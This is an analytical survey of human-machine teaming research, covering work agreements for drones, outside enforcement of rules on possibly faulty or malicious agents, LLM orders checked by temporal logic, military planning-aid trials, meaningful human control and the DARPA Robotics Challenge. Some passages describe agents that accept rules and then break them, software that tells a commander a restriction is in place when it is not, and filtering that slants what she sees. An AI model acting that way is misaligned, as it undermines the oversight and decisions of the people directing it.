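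Their example is a machine that endlessly repeats three actions: turn left, turn right and move straight ahead. A person wants to prohibit left turns, but the program contains nothing that the prohibition could change. A developer therefore adds a variable called tl_permitted, and the program now turns left only if this variable is true. The anchor is a simple translation:

prohibited(turn_left) → tl_permitted = false

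In the second version, the machine has a map instead of that switch. The map assigns a desirability to every position on the ground, and the machine uses it to decide where to go. The anchor gives positions on the machine's left a low desirability, so the machine tends not to turn left.

These two anchors implement the same agreement with different strength. Setting tl_permitted to false removes the left turn, while lowering the values on the map only makes it less attractive. For example, if the anchor reduces the desirability of the left side from 8 to 1, but obstacles have reduced the values straight ahead and on the right to 0, the left is still the best choice and the machine turns left despite the prohibition. The anchor also has to keep updating the map, because different positions are on the machine's left after each turn.

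Anchors can also carry information in the other direction. A drone's flight software might store only a voltage and a distance, and an anchor could translate them into "unable to reach the command post". Without that translation, the drone could not report to the commander why it refused the order.

Van Diggelen and colleagues say their teaming software can be added without changing the autonomous system's internal capabilities. But in their left-turn example, a developer had to change the program. A customer who buys a drone with closed software may therefore be able to add a way to discuss left turns with it, but not a way to enforce an agreement about them.

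### Anchors for neural networks and language models

Neural networks make this problem harder. HATCL represents each concept, such as "village" or "left turn", as a separate symbol. A neural network represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many elements, and the same elements take part in many patterns, so there is usually no single variable that a developer can set to false. In 2019, van Diggelen and colleagues left open how to connect HATCL with neural networks.

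How hard it is to enforce a rule from outside an agent depends partly on what the rule applies to. If a network outputs steering commands, an ordinary program can block every command to turn left. A rule about a concept the network has to recognise, such as "do not follow civilian vehicles", is harder to enforce because the block works only if something reliably identifies civilian vehicles.

Researchers have since found partial ways to reach such concepts. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have named and then bases its answer on them, so a person can change the answer by correcting a concept. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues steered a language model by adding a calculated pattern to its internal activity. This can change what the model tends to write, but it is more like the lowered values on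 the map than the switch for left turns.

A language-model agent also accepts rules in ordinary words. The commander can tell it not to fly over the village, and it can answer that it understands. Developers therefore don't have to write a new term for every rule, but the agent may not follow the instruction later in the mission.

Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, give the language model a narrower job. It translates a person's order into signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. An order to reach the well within four minutes and stay out of the village all that time would look like this:

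◇[0,4) well ∧ □[0,4) ¬village

The diamond means "at some time in this period" and the square means "throughout this period".

Conventional software then checks whether the drone can carry out the order. It splits the formula into simpler parts and works out, for each part, the states from which the drone could comply despite disturbances such as wind. If the drone's current state qualifies for every part, a conventional planner calculates the route. Otherwise the software rejects the order and sends the language model the parts that failed. The model then explains the problem and asks the person to change the order. In the example, it might explain that the drone can't reach the well in four minutes.

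In one test, Choi and colleagues gave three language models an impossible mission. GPT-4o judged it feasible when asked for its own opinion, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no clear answer. The software correctly rejected the translations from all three. These were older models, and a single mission is little evidence of how often they would make such mistakes, but the test shows why a separate check can be useful.

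Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their software may approve an impossible order because it checks each part separately. Suppose the drone can reach the well in three minutes by crossing the village, but going around takes six, which is too long. The drone can reach the well in time or avoid the village, but not both.

Some ways of splitting an order cause the opposite mistake, where the software rejects an order that the drone could have carried out. For example, an order to be over the well with the camera on at some point can become two orders, one to reach the well at some point and one to keep the camera on throughout. The software may then reject the order if the battery can't power the camera for that long.

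The check also doesn't show that the translation matches what the person meant. If the language model turns "stay out of the village" into "stay in the village", the software will approve the order as long as the drone can carry it out. The commander could catch this error if the system translated the formula back into ordinary language and showed it to her before take-off.

This work therefore makes progress on one of the three reasons for answering an order, incapability, and covers the team's goals only if someone includes them in the formula. It mostly avoids the open question of 2019, because the language model translates the order while conventional software with explicit variables does the planning. A drone flown by a neural network from camera images would still need something other than those variables to anchor the order.

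### Whether control and autonomy are compatible

Van Diggelen and colleagues maintain that work agreements make an agent directable from outside without compromising its autonomy. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. An agent is autonomous if it chooses its own commitments.
2. A work agreement binds an agent only once the agent has accepted it.
3. An accepted agreement limits what the agent may do, and so gives someone else a degree of control over it.
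4. Outside control is therefore compatible with autonomy.

People who sign an employment contract are in a similar position. They choose to take the job, and from then on the employer can tell them when to start work. Most of us would not say they have stopped being autonomous.

The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of autonomy. If autonomy means freedom from outside control, the drone has less of it after accepting an agreement. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe an agreement as a voluntary restriction on autonomy. They can still hold that the agent keeps its autonomy in the sense of the first premise, because it helped decide on the restriction.

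A commander might object that she doesn't control a drone that can refuse her orders. This is a serious problem in an emergency, and more so if the drone is armed and the law requires human control. One answer is to limit the grounds for refusal, for example by letting the drone refuse a flight it can't complete but never an order to stop. The commander's control over the most important actions then doesn't depend on the drone's judgement, but the drone has no choice about that rule. The TNO group's development software lets engineers configure fixed agreements for a system, so some agreements are presumably settled before any drone can respond to them.

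Acceptance doesn't guarantee control either, since an agent can violate an agreement. The person in charge needs a way to detect the violation and act on it. An agent that refuses openly may leave her with more control than one that accepts everything and fails silently, because after a refusal she can still send another drone.

Others may doubt that a programmed agent accepts anything voluntarily. If developers wrote the rule that makes drone 2 reject flights beyond its range, they seem to have decided on the refusal in advance. Clancey would presumably add that the drone has no projects of its own for the agreement to restrict.

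This objection is convincing if "voluntary" has its full human meaning, and it is a good reason to keep responsibility with people. Engineers can use a weaker meaning, in which acceptance is voluntary if it depends on the agent's own information and goals at the time. A drone makes such a choice if it would accept the flight with a full battery and reject it with an empty one. If it accepts every proposal, it isn't choosing in this sense, and the commander learns nothing from its acceptance. The argument therefore holds for a functional kind of autonomy, but doesn't show that a drone can make a promise as a person can.

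The need for semantic anchors is another limit, because an agent can reliably agree only to what its designers can anchor. An agreement not to fly over the village can refer to coordinates, but the drone may have no way to measure fear, which an agreement not to frighten the villagers would require. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept this limit and plan to investigate which kinds of system allow which anchors.

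The teaming software might accept an agreement that the flight software can't carry out. The commander would then believe that the drone was avoiding noisy flights near houses when its flight software had no such restriction. A safer design would reject any such proposal, although this would make the drone seem less cooperative in conversation. This matters more with language-model agents because they can fluently discuss almost any agreement, including ones that the rest of the system doesn't support.

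### Policies

Some rules should apply whether or not agents accept them. A policy is a rule on agents' behaviour that applies to a whole group and is enforced from outside the agent. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare policies to laws and work agreements to contracts. The two kinds of policy are authorisation policies, which state what is permitted, and obligation policies, which state what an agent must do in a given situation.

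Suppose drone 3 has agreed to tell the commander before it changes tasks. If drone 7 replaces it, drone 7 has no duty to tell her until it accepts a similar agreement. But if a policy requires all drones to report changes of task, drone 7 must do so as soon as it joins the swarm.

Bradshaw and colleagues at IHMC developed a policy system called KAoS, partly to keep faulty or malicious agents within set limits. Such agents can't be relied on to obey the limits themselves, so the limits have to be enforced from outside. For example, if a rule forbids flights over a village, separate software can block a command that would take a drone there, even if the drone's planner has chosen that route.

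Outside software can enforce prohibitions more easily than obligations. It can block a flight, but if drone 7 fails to report a change of task, blocking its next command won't produce the report. The software has to detect the change and send the report itself, or alert someone that the report is missing. Policies also still need anchors. A rule about the village requires a reliable position, and a rule about hostile vehicles requires some way to tell which vehicles are hostile.

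The compatibility argument doesn't apply to policies, because the agent has no say in them. Policies directly reduce the agent's self-direction, but not its self-sufficiency. They are therefore better where a violation would be intolerable, while work agreements suit matters the agent may know more about than the person proposing the rule. The commander might forbid flights over the village by policy and negotiate with each drone over how often it will report.

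### Trials of work agreements

Researchers have built work agreements into several systems, but have less evidence on how much the agreements help people. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* describes an early use on warships, where a machine assesses the situation independently of the human operator. Working agreements between the two set lower and upper limits on the automation, so that it can take on more work when the operator is overloaded and less when things are quiet.

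*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports a test with eight naval officers in a realistic simulated command centre. Adaptive automation had an overall efficiency effect of 60%, rising to 65% in the more complicated scenarios, and the researchers found no negative side effects. The effect is large, but it comes from a small group. The test evaluated adaptive automation as a whole, so it doesn't show how much any agreed limits contributed.

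Mioch and colleagues tested their work agreements in TRADR, a European project on robots for disaster response. The robot adapted its behaviour to the team as intended, and they refined the model based on the tests. A later project report by Kruijff-Korbayová describes working agreements as part of the software that helps the team keep track of its tasks, which the project tried out in an evaluation exercise.

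*Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* extends agreements to three parties: a first responder, a team leader and an AI agent. The agreements specify who should be involved, what kind of notification they receive and whether the robot should take over a task when changing weather threatens the responder. Thirteen firefighters and 11 specialists in human-agent teaming contributed to the research. Their contributions can show whether the agreements make sense to the people who would use them. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare teams with work agreements to similar teams with the same robot but no agreements.

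People may also not want as much control as designers offer them. Schmidbauer (2023) cites earlier findings that workers tend to prefer giving up tasks and control to a robot, and that having a say in how tasks are allocated may not make them more satisfied. If the commander feels the same way, she may leave the swarm's default agreements unchanged. The engineers who chose those defaults would then have more influence than she does over what the drones do.

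## How the requirements are studied in defence

How much a commander wants to direct her drones, and how much she can, depends on the mission. Before choosing teaming functions for a military team, van Diggelen and colleagues describe it along five dimensions:

- Environment: how much the surroundings change, and how predictably. In a fast-changing place it is harder to keep everyone informed and to tell when a machine is near the limit of what it can handle.
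- Task: how long each round of work lasts, how much the members depend on one another, and how urgent and risky the work is.
- Organisation: how many members there are, how far apart they work, how much they differ in skill and authority, and how readily they can change course.
- Dynamics: whether the team is permanent or assembled for one occasion, and whether it is preparing, acting or reviewing what it did.
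- Communication: who exchanges messages with whom, how much a message can convey, and how reliable the network is.

They apply these dimensions to three scenarios, which place very different demands on the partners.

| | Mine hunting | Base surveillance | House search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | A ship's crew and a swarm of underwater vehicles | A commander and a swarm of drones | One soldier and one ground robot |
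| Surroundings | Static and predictable | Usually quiet, with sudden anomalies | Changing and unpredictable |
| Time pressure | Usually low | Often high once an anomaly appears | Average |
| Best chance to coordinate | Before the dive | When the drones call the commander | Between houses, and through regular updates |
| Main demand | Common ground and prior agreements | A quick return to the situation | Consistent behaviour and well-founded trust |

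In mine hunting, the crew can neither watch the vehicles closely nor redirect them while they are out of contact. Observability and directability are therefore weakest when something unexpected happens, so the team has to settle as much as it can beforehand, and it has plenty of time to do so. For example, a vehicle needs instructions in advance on whether to mark a half-buried object, wait beside it or move on. The crew and the vehicle also need a shared definition of what is worth reporting.

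The base commander can talk to her drones at any time, but usually has little reason to until they alert her. She then needs enough common ground to understand the problem within seconds, because she can't direct anyone sensibly until she does.

In a house search, interpredictability matters most. A soldier who follows the robot into a room relies on its report that the room is empty, so he needs to know when its reports are less reliable than usual, perhaps in the dark. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend regular updates and requests for confirmation here, because the risk is high and the time pressure only moderate. The same updates and requests would overwhelm the base commander and never reach the minehunter. The soldier and the robot can also review their work after each house, and the robot may have to repair the soldier's trust after a mistake.

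Van Diggelen and colleagues mention a more extreme case, the Goalkeeper gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles. The crew has so little time during an attack that it has to exercise most of its control beforehand, by deciding when to switch the gun on and what it may fire at.

These priorities come from an analysis of the scenarios. Researchers could test them by removing one function at a time, such as prior agreements or regular updates, and measuring how much each team's performance drops.

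### The simulated base

The TNO group built a prototype of the surveillance scenario in Gazebo, a program for simulating robots. The prototype contains a model of a military compound, possible threats nearby, and a swarm of drones that can plan their paths, detect objects, stream video and identify threats by themselves.

The group then added its teaming software, the Social Artificial Intelligence Layer (SAIL). The prototype included proactive communication, work agreements, shared situation awareness, an estimate of the commander's state, and the message language. It did not include other functions in the group's framework, such as explanations and joint training.

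The commander deals with one on-screen avatar that represents the whole swarm. She can speak to it, type or use a touch screen, and it can look up information, pass her questions to the drones or arrange a work agreement with them. This means she doesn't have to talk to each drone separately. But the avatar could also hide differences between the drones, for instance by reporting that "the swarm" is watching the road when only one drone has a clear view.

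The prototype showed that a detection by a simulated drone could pass through the teaming software to the commander's screens. It didn't establish that commanders would understand a threat sooner or make better decisions with SAIL than without it. Van Diggelen and colleagues left validation to later work and wanted methods that would also cover the long-term aspects of teaming. A TNO report (2021) describes a later version of the software, which TNO built from scratch.

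The TNO group's work on SAIL was part of a wider NATO effort. The group presented it at a NATO symposium on human-autonomy teaming in 2018, and NATO research groups have since studied adjustable collaboration with machines and human control over them. Their meetings let defence laboratories compare concepts and scenarios, but a shared framework still needs experiments with people.

### A software pilot in a drone crew

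Researchers at Arizona State University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran experiments in which software filled one of the three positions in a drone crew. These experiments varied whether a human or software did a crew member's job, whereas the Army's transparency experiments varied what an agent displayed.

*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes the simulator. A pilot flies the aircraft, a photographer operates the camera and a navigator plans the route. They try to photograph as many ground targets as possible in a 40-minute mission. Nobody can do this alone, because the navigator knows the restrictions near each target, the pilot has to fly within them at a height and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer has to confirm a good picture before the pilot moves on.

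In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers compared three kinds of crew that differed in their pilot. Participants always served as navigator and photographer. The pilot was a computer model of human thinking, another participant new to the task, or a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right time. The crews communicated by text.

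The crews with the experimenter did best. Those with the software pilot performed about as well overall as those with a novice, but they dealt with individual targets less efficiently. A researcher who looked only at the overall score might have concluded that the software was as good a crew member as a novice.

The team also studied how crew members shared information. A member *pushes* information by sending it without a request and *pulls* it by asking. If the navigator sends the restrictions for the next target while the pilot is still leaving the last one, the pilot can start adjusting at once, rather than having to ask and perhaps reaching the target before the navigator answers. In a 2017 analysis, Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that crews with the software pilot pushed and pulled less information than all-human crews. Crews that pushed more information tended to have better situation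 awareness and performance.

Pushing information depends on interpredictability, because the sender has to foresee what a partner will need. But the analysis shows only a correlation, and good crews may push more because they have more time to send messages. The experimenter was both better at coordinating and more experienced than the novices, so either difference could explain the experimenter's success. A cleaner test would run the same software pilot with and without a rule for sending information early.

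Crews with the software pilot had more trouble with surprises. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that covers this research, reports that human-autonomy teams scored significantly lower on coordinated awareness of the situation. The review links this to agents that fail to anticipate and coordinate, especially when an unexpected obstacle arises. It also reports that these teams struggle to reorganise when they meet a new kind of problem.

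Demir and colleagues examined this rigidity in 2019 by analysing how the crews' communication patterns changed over time. Crews with the software pilot kept too closely to one pattern, while crews of novices varied too much. The experimenter's crews fell in between and performed best. A team can therefore be too predictable. A pilot who always asks for information in the same order is easy to predict, but may keep to that order even after the navigator's screen has failed.

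In a later experiment, a hidden experimenter played the software pilot so that the researchers could control its mistakes. They made displays fail, had the pilot behave wrongly and simulated a cyber-attack. McNeese and colleagues reported in 2021 that trust in the supposed agent declined over time, even in the crews that performed best. Participants in the weakest crews trusted both the agent and their human partner less. The decline may have been reasonable, since the agent did fail. The researchers would need similar crews that faced no failures to find out how much of the decline the failures caused.

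The original software pilot could handle only a limited range of text messages. A current language model would understand its crewmates far better, but it might still send the right information too late. Repeating the experiment with such a model would help show how much of the earlier difficulty came from language and how much from timing and anticipation.

### Uncrewed aircraft beside crewed fighters

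The US Air Force is now testing a similar partnership in real aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. Anduril builds one of them, the YFQ-44A. In *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, Losey (2025) reported that the company emphasised semi-autonomous piloting in the jet's first test flight.

By September 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A had flown alongside crewed F-35 fighters, but Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, wrote that the company was still working towards a true teaming demonstration. General Atomics' rival FQ-42A had also flown with crewed fighters, and Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, wrote that actual teaming trials were also still to come.

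Aircraft can fly in formation by following a plan that everyone received before take-off, which resembles what Bratman calls prepackaged cooperation. To show joint activity, the test would have to require the crewed and uncrewed aircraft to respond to each other.

The Air Force came closer to this in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, calls the event a demonstration of airborne tactical control. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, reports that the F-22 will be the first fighter from which Air Force pilots direct these aircraft.

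In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several uncrewed aircraft had flown in formation and carried out tactics against opponents beyond visual range. Shield AI's Hivemind software flew the aircraft. This is evidence that the aircraft can coordinate with one another in the air, which is different from coordinating with a pilot.

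The F-22 flight is good evidence of basic directability because its pilot could direct another aircraft from the fighter. A single success doesn't establish how often the aircraft would misinterpret an order, how well the pilot could predict its next move, or how much attention the pilot has left for flying the F-22. Researchers could measure all three by giving pilots the same mission with and without an uncrewed partner, and changing the plan halfway through.

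Large exercises are a chance to collect such data. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described plans to try the drones alongside crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. An exercise includes more of the confusion of real operations than a staged demonstration does, but so many things change at once that it may be hard to tell why a team did well.

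An older Air Force project shows how one person might direct several machines without flying each one. Lyons and colleagues describe IMPACT, a system in which an operator calls a play and software agents work out which uncrewed vehicles should do what. The operator can change any part of a play while it is under way, and the agents reassign vehicles to keep to the operator's intent. The operator can also let the agents respond automatically to events that operator and agents have agreed on beforehand. A fighter pilot with little time would probably want that option, but the pilot would then be making part of the decision before the event.

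### Trials of planning aids

The Air Force has published more figures about software that proposes battle plans. It tests these tools in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Officers and software receive the same sort of problem and produce *courses of action*, or options for dealing with it. In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in August 2025, they had to choose aircraft and weapons to strike a set of targets. One problem in DASH 3 was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

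| Trial | Human planners | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds, not all of them workable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options workable | Less than a minute, with 97% workable for the best tool |

The DASH 2 figures come from a speech by Major General Robert Claude, reported in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The planners needed 320 seconds per option and the software 0.8, so the software was about 400 times as fast. Claude added that the software's options were not necessarily fully viable. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports an early result that the machines created 30 times more options than human-only teams. Claude's figures, ten options from the software and three from the planners, give a much smaller ratio,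 so the two reports presumably count different things.

The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the DASH 3 figures. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that at least one of the tools made fewer errors than the people did. This is a clear improvement on DASH 2, where speed came with doubts about quality. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the Air Force compares its best tool with typical human performance. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average team, or the best tool with the best team.

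Faster planning also saves less time if people have to check the results. Suppose a planner needs two minutes to check each option. Ten options then take 20 minutes, which is longer than the DASH 2 staff needed to write three of their own. If the planner trusts the software and checks nothing, some faulty plans will get through. Even at 97% viability, and assuming that errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan in ten is faulty is

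1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

A workable plan can still be wrong for the operation. The software might find an excellent way to destroy a bridge that the commander intends to use the next day. To avoid this, the software needs common ground with her about the purpose of the operation. A score for tactical validity may not capture whether it has that common ground.

The published comparisons therefore measure how well the machines plan more than how well they work with people. The Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, says researchers at DASH 2 also collected data on operators' performance, workload and teaming. It concludes that AI can speed up decisions while people remain at the centre of the process. The timings support the claim about speed. To test whether people remain at the centre, the most useful figures would be how often operators changed or rejected a proposal,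 and how many of the faulty proposals they caught. Comparing people who use the tool with people and tools working separately would show whether the combination improves results.

### The demand for human control

Faster planning makes an old concern about military machines more urgent. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI could select targets faster than people can verify them. An officer who receives ten strike options in eight seconds may formally approve one without having had time to understand it.

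Campaigners use the term *meaningful human control* to rule out this kind of approval. The British organisation Article 36 introduced it into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made it more precise in 2018 with two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the *tracing* condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their responsibility for it.

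Suppose the commander's drones were armed and one fired at a farmer's van. The system would fail the tracking condition if it couldn't respond to the difference between a farmer and an attacker. It would fail the tracing condition if nobody involved, including the commander who approved the strike, had understood how the drone classified vans.

#### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every target, so an officer might exercise judgment by deciding to activate a weapon in a particular area for a limited time.

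Several of its rules closely match the requirements of teaming. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, and this supports interpredictability. The system must give transparent feedback on its status, as observability requires. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, a basic form of directability. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for input. This resembles the duty to report trouble in a joint activity.

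Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Most such systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and another round of approval before fielding. A substantial change to an approved system's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new review. This partly addresses the problem of updates that break users' expectations, although a change too small for a new review might still surprise an operator.

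One exception to the senior review covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects such as missiles. A weapon like Goalkeeper seems to qualify. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't cover TNO's surveillance drones, even if a commander relied on their reports when ordering a strike.

Lawfare points out that the directive only determines which weapons need additional scrutiny. It does not ban any, although people often assume it does. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and to the problem of accountability.

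The text may also have changed already or be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. In teaming terms, this combines observability with directability. The definition includes nothing equivalent to common ground, so a system could meet it even if its operator misunderstood what the system was trying to do.

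Specialists disagree about what the update should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other machines, because that software may make the decision to strike. A piece in Just Security argues for a narrower revision that would tighten the existing definitions. Under the broader definition, a planning aid like those in DASH would count as a weapon once it could order a strike without an operator, but not while it only made proposals.

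#### Does teaming provide that control?

The TNO group argues that teaming preserves human control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen and three colleagues, develops this argument. It describes control as something that several people exercise over a long period, before and during an operation. For example, an engineer exercises control by limiting what a drone may do, an officer by setting the rules for a mission, and a commander by calling off a search.

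TNO's account suits the minehunter particularly well because it allows the vehicles to be under meaningful control while they are out of contact, provided that the crew understood the agreements it made before the dive and the vehicles keep to them. This would be impossible if meaningful control required constant supervision. Recorded agreements could also help with tracing, because investigators could look up who proposed a rule and who accepted it.

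Critics can reply that spreading control over many people makes it easier for each to deny responsibility. The engineer didn't choose the target, the officer didn't see it, and the commander relied on the drone's classification. Calling the drone a teammate adds another party to blame, the only one that nobody can punish. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related danger she calls the *moral crumple zone*. The nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

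TNO's prototype shows how this could happen, because its software filters what the commander sees. If it never shows her the van, or shows it only from an angle that makes it look most threatening, she makes the decision but the software has strongly influenced it. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the difference in authority between the drones and the commander as relatively low, which they justify by saying that the task is mainly surveillance. That justification would no longer hold if the drones were armed.

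The two positions are partly compatible. Good teaming functions make the commander more likely to know what is happening and be able to change it, and without those abilities her responsibility would be largely a formality. But the functions don't determine who answers for a mistake. An armed force has to settle that through its chain of command, and shouldn't hold a commander responsible for a decision she had no realistic chance to understand or stop. Even if a team meets the three requirements in quiet conditions, its commander may not have that chance when twenty contacts appear at once.

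An American defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would write the need for human judgment into law, without specifying what that judgment involves. It would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. If those reports recorded what operators had seen and how long they had to respond, they would provide evidence about human control that demonstrations and planning trials can't.

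## How the requirements are studied in crisis management

Firefighters searching a collapsed building with a robot need much the same from it as soldiers searching a house, but they usually have less chance to prepare. An army unit can train with its drones for months, whereas people and machines responding to an earthquake may never have worked together and have to rely on what they can infer from each other's roles.

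Several organisations may also arrive with no common command. Suppose a fire service, an ambulance service and a volunteer group all send teams into the same flooded district. A fire officer orders a drone to search the school while a paramedic wants it to keep filming a damaged bridge. Neither outranks the other, so the drone's software can't use rank to choose between them. The organisations may also use the same words differently. The volunteers might mark a house as "searched" after only shouting through the door, and the fire service might assume they went inside.

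The disaster may also have damaged communications, so rescuers can lose contact with a robot halfway through a task, before anyone has agreed what it should do next. TNO's minehunter crew, by contrast, knows before each dive that it will lose contact with its vehicles and can plan for it.

Finally, somebody has to decide who gets help first when, for example, two people are trapped and there is only one robot. Most research covers only one or two of these difficulties at a time.

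### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

DARPA imitated poor communications in a contest for disaster robots. In its first stage, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, 26 teams from eight countries remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. The robot had to walk across mud, hills and debris; connect a hose to a spigot and turn a valve; and get into a car, drive it and get out again. Each team attempted five versions of each of these three tasks, with 30 minutes per attempt. DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending little data, which it hoped would encourage them to make the robot more autonomous.

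The IHMC team, which included Johnson, chose to build a good partnership between the robot and its operator, even if this meant sending more data. Its interdependence analysis of the hose task showed where each could help. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't spend time teaching the robot to recognise it. The operator or the robot could position the robot's hand, but neither was fully reliable, so the team supported both methods.

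Johnson and colleagues describe how the operator's screen met their three requirements. For observability, it showed a three-dimensional model of the surroundings that the operator could view from any angle. This was essential when the robot picked up the hose, because the robot's hand blocked the camera's view of it. The operator changed the viewpoint an average of 34 times per attempt. For predictability, a virtual arm showed where the real one would go before it moved, in green if the robot could reach that position and in red if it couldn't. For directability, the operator could drag the virtual arm to a better position.

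The operator also placed a virtual hose over the real one to show the robot where the hose was. As the robot moved, small errors in its estimate of its position built up, and the virtual hose drifted away from the picture of the real one. The operator could see the robot's error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the rest. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of its five hose attempts, so removing it because it was rarely used would have been a serious mistake.

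The team learned most from a failed attempt at automation. It recorded a successful grasp as a script, a fixed sequence of actions that the robot could replay. The script often failed because the robot couldn't tell whether it was holding the hose, and the operator no longer had a chance to check. The developers then made the script pause before each step and display what would come next, but an operator who spotted a mistake could still only abandon the script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

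In the contest, the team ran about ten scripts in each hose attempt, and half of the scripts needed no intervention. On average, the operator paused scripts nine times and corrected seven actions per attempt. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time.

IHMC won with 52 of a possible 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, so better balance alone probably doesn't explain its lead. The partnership didn't use much data, since only three of the nine teams in the published results saved more of it.

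#### What one victory can support

The contest is good evidence that designers can turn observability, predictability and directability into working software, and that a team built this way can beat strong competitors. It is much weaker evidence that the method caused the victory, because the teams also differed in their programmers, their walking software and how well they had trained their operators. The same engineers might have built equally good controls without an interdependence table, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented these features without the method.

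The history of the script is more informative than the ranking, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the developers added a preview and then a way to intervene. But they did this to fix a problem and didn't measure each version. For a proper test, several operators would need to do the hose task with every version, in a random order, so that practice didn't favour the newest version.

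### The 2015 finals

Real robots competed in the finals in California in June 2015. They had an hour to complete eight tasks, which included driving a car and cutting a hole in a wall. According to The Robot Report, Team KAIST from South Korea won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC also completed all eight tasks and came second in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects teams' own accounts of the contest, in which operators as well as robots caused many of the problems. In all six of the top teams, an operator made a major error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. The researchers, who had competed as a joint team from Carnegie Mellon University and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, had expected robots to be the main difficulty. They came to think that better interaction between people and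 robots would be the cheapest way to improve performance.

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) robot fell twice, once because of an operator's error and once because of a software mistake. The team's final report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), describes adding a co-pilot for the finals. The co-pilot kept a checklist based on mistakes from practice runs and stepped in when the operator was about to make one. Two more people planned the order of the work. One robot thus needed four people in the control room, and much of the coordination that kept it upright took place among them.

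No robot in the finals was fully autonomous or fully under remote control. Typically, a person pointed out an object, the robot planned its movements and kept its balance, and the person could correct its footsteps. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, told MIT Technology Review (2015) that the robots were "mostly just puppets". Atkeson and colleagues' account suggests that the robots did more than that, although none could have followed an order such as "turn valve 204" by itself.

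Two incidents illustrate the requirements. In one, a team's software estimated the forces on its robot and stopped it when it was about to push itself over while using a drill. Unlike the autopilots in icy conditions described earlier, the software gave the remote operator time to step in. In the other, a robot reportedly lost contact with its operators while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues point out that it could easily have stopped or finished the course on its own. The hardware could do either, but nobody had decided in advance what the robot should do if the link failed.

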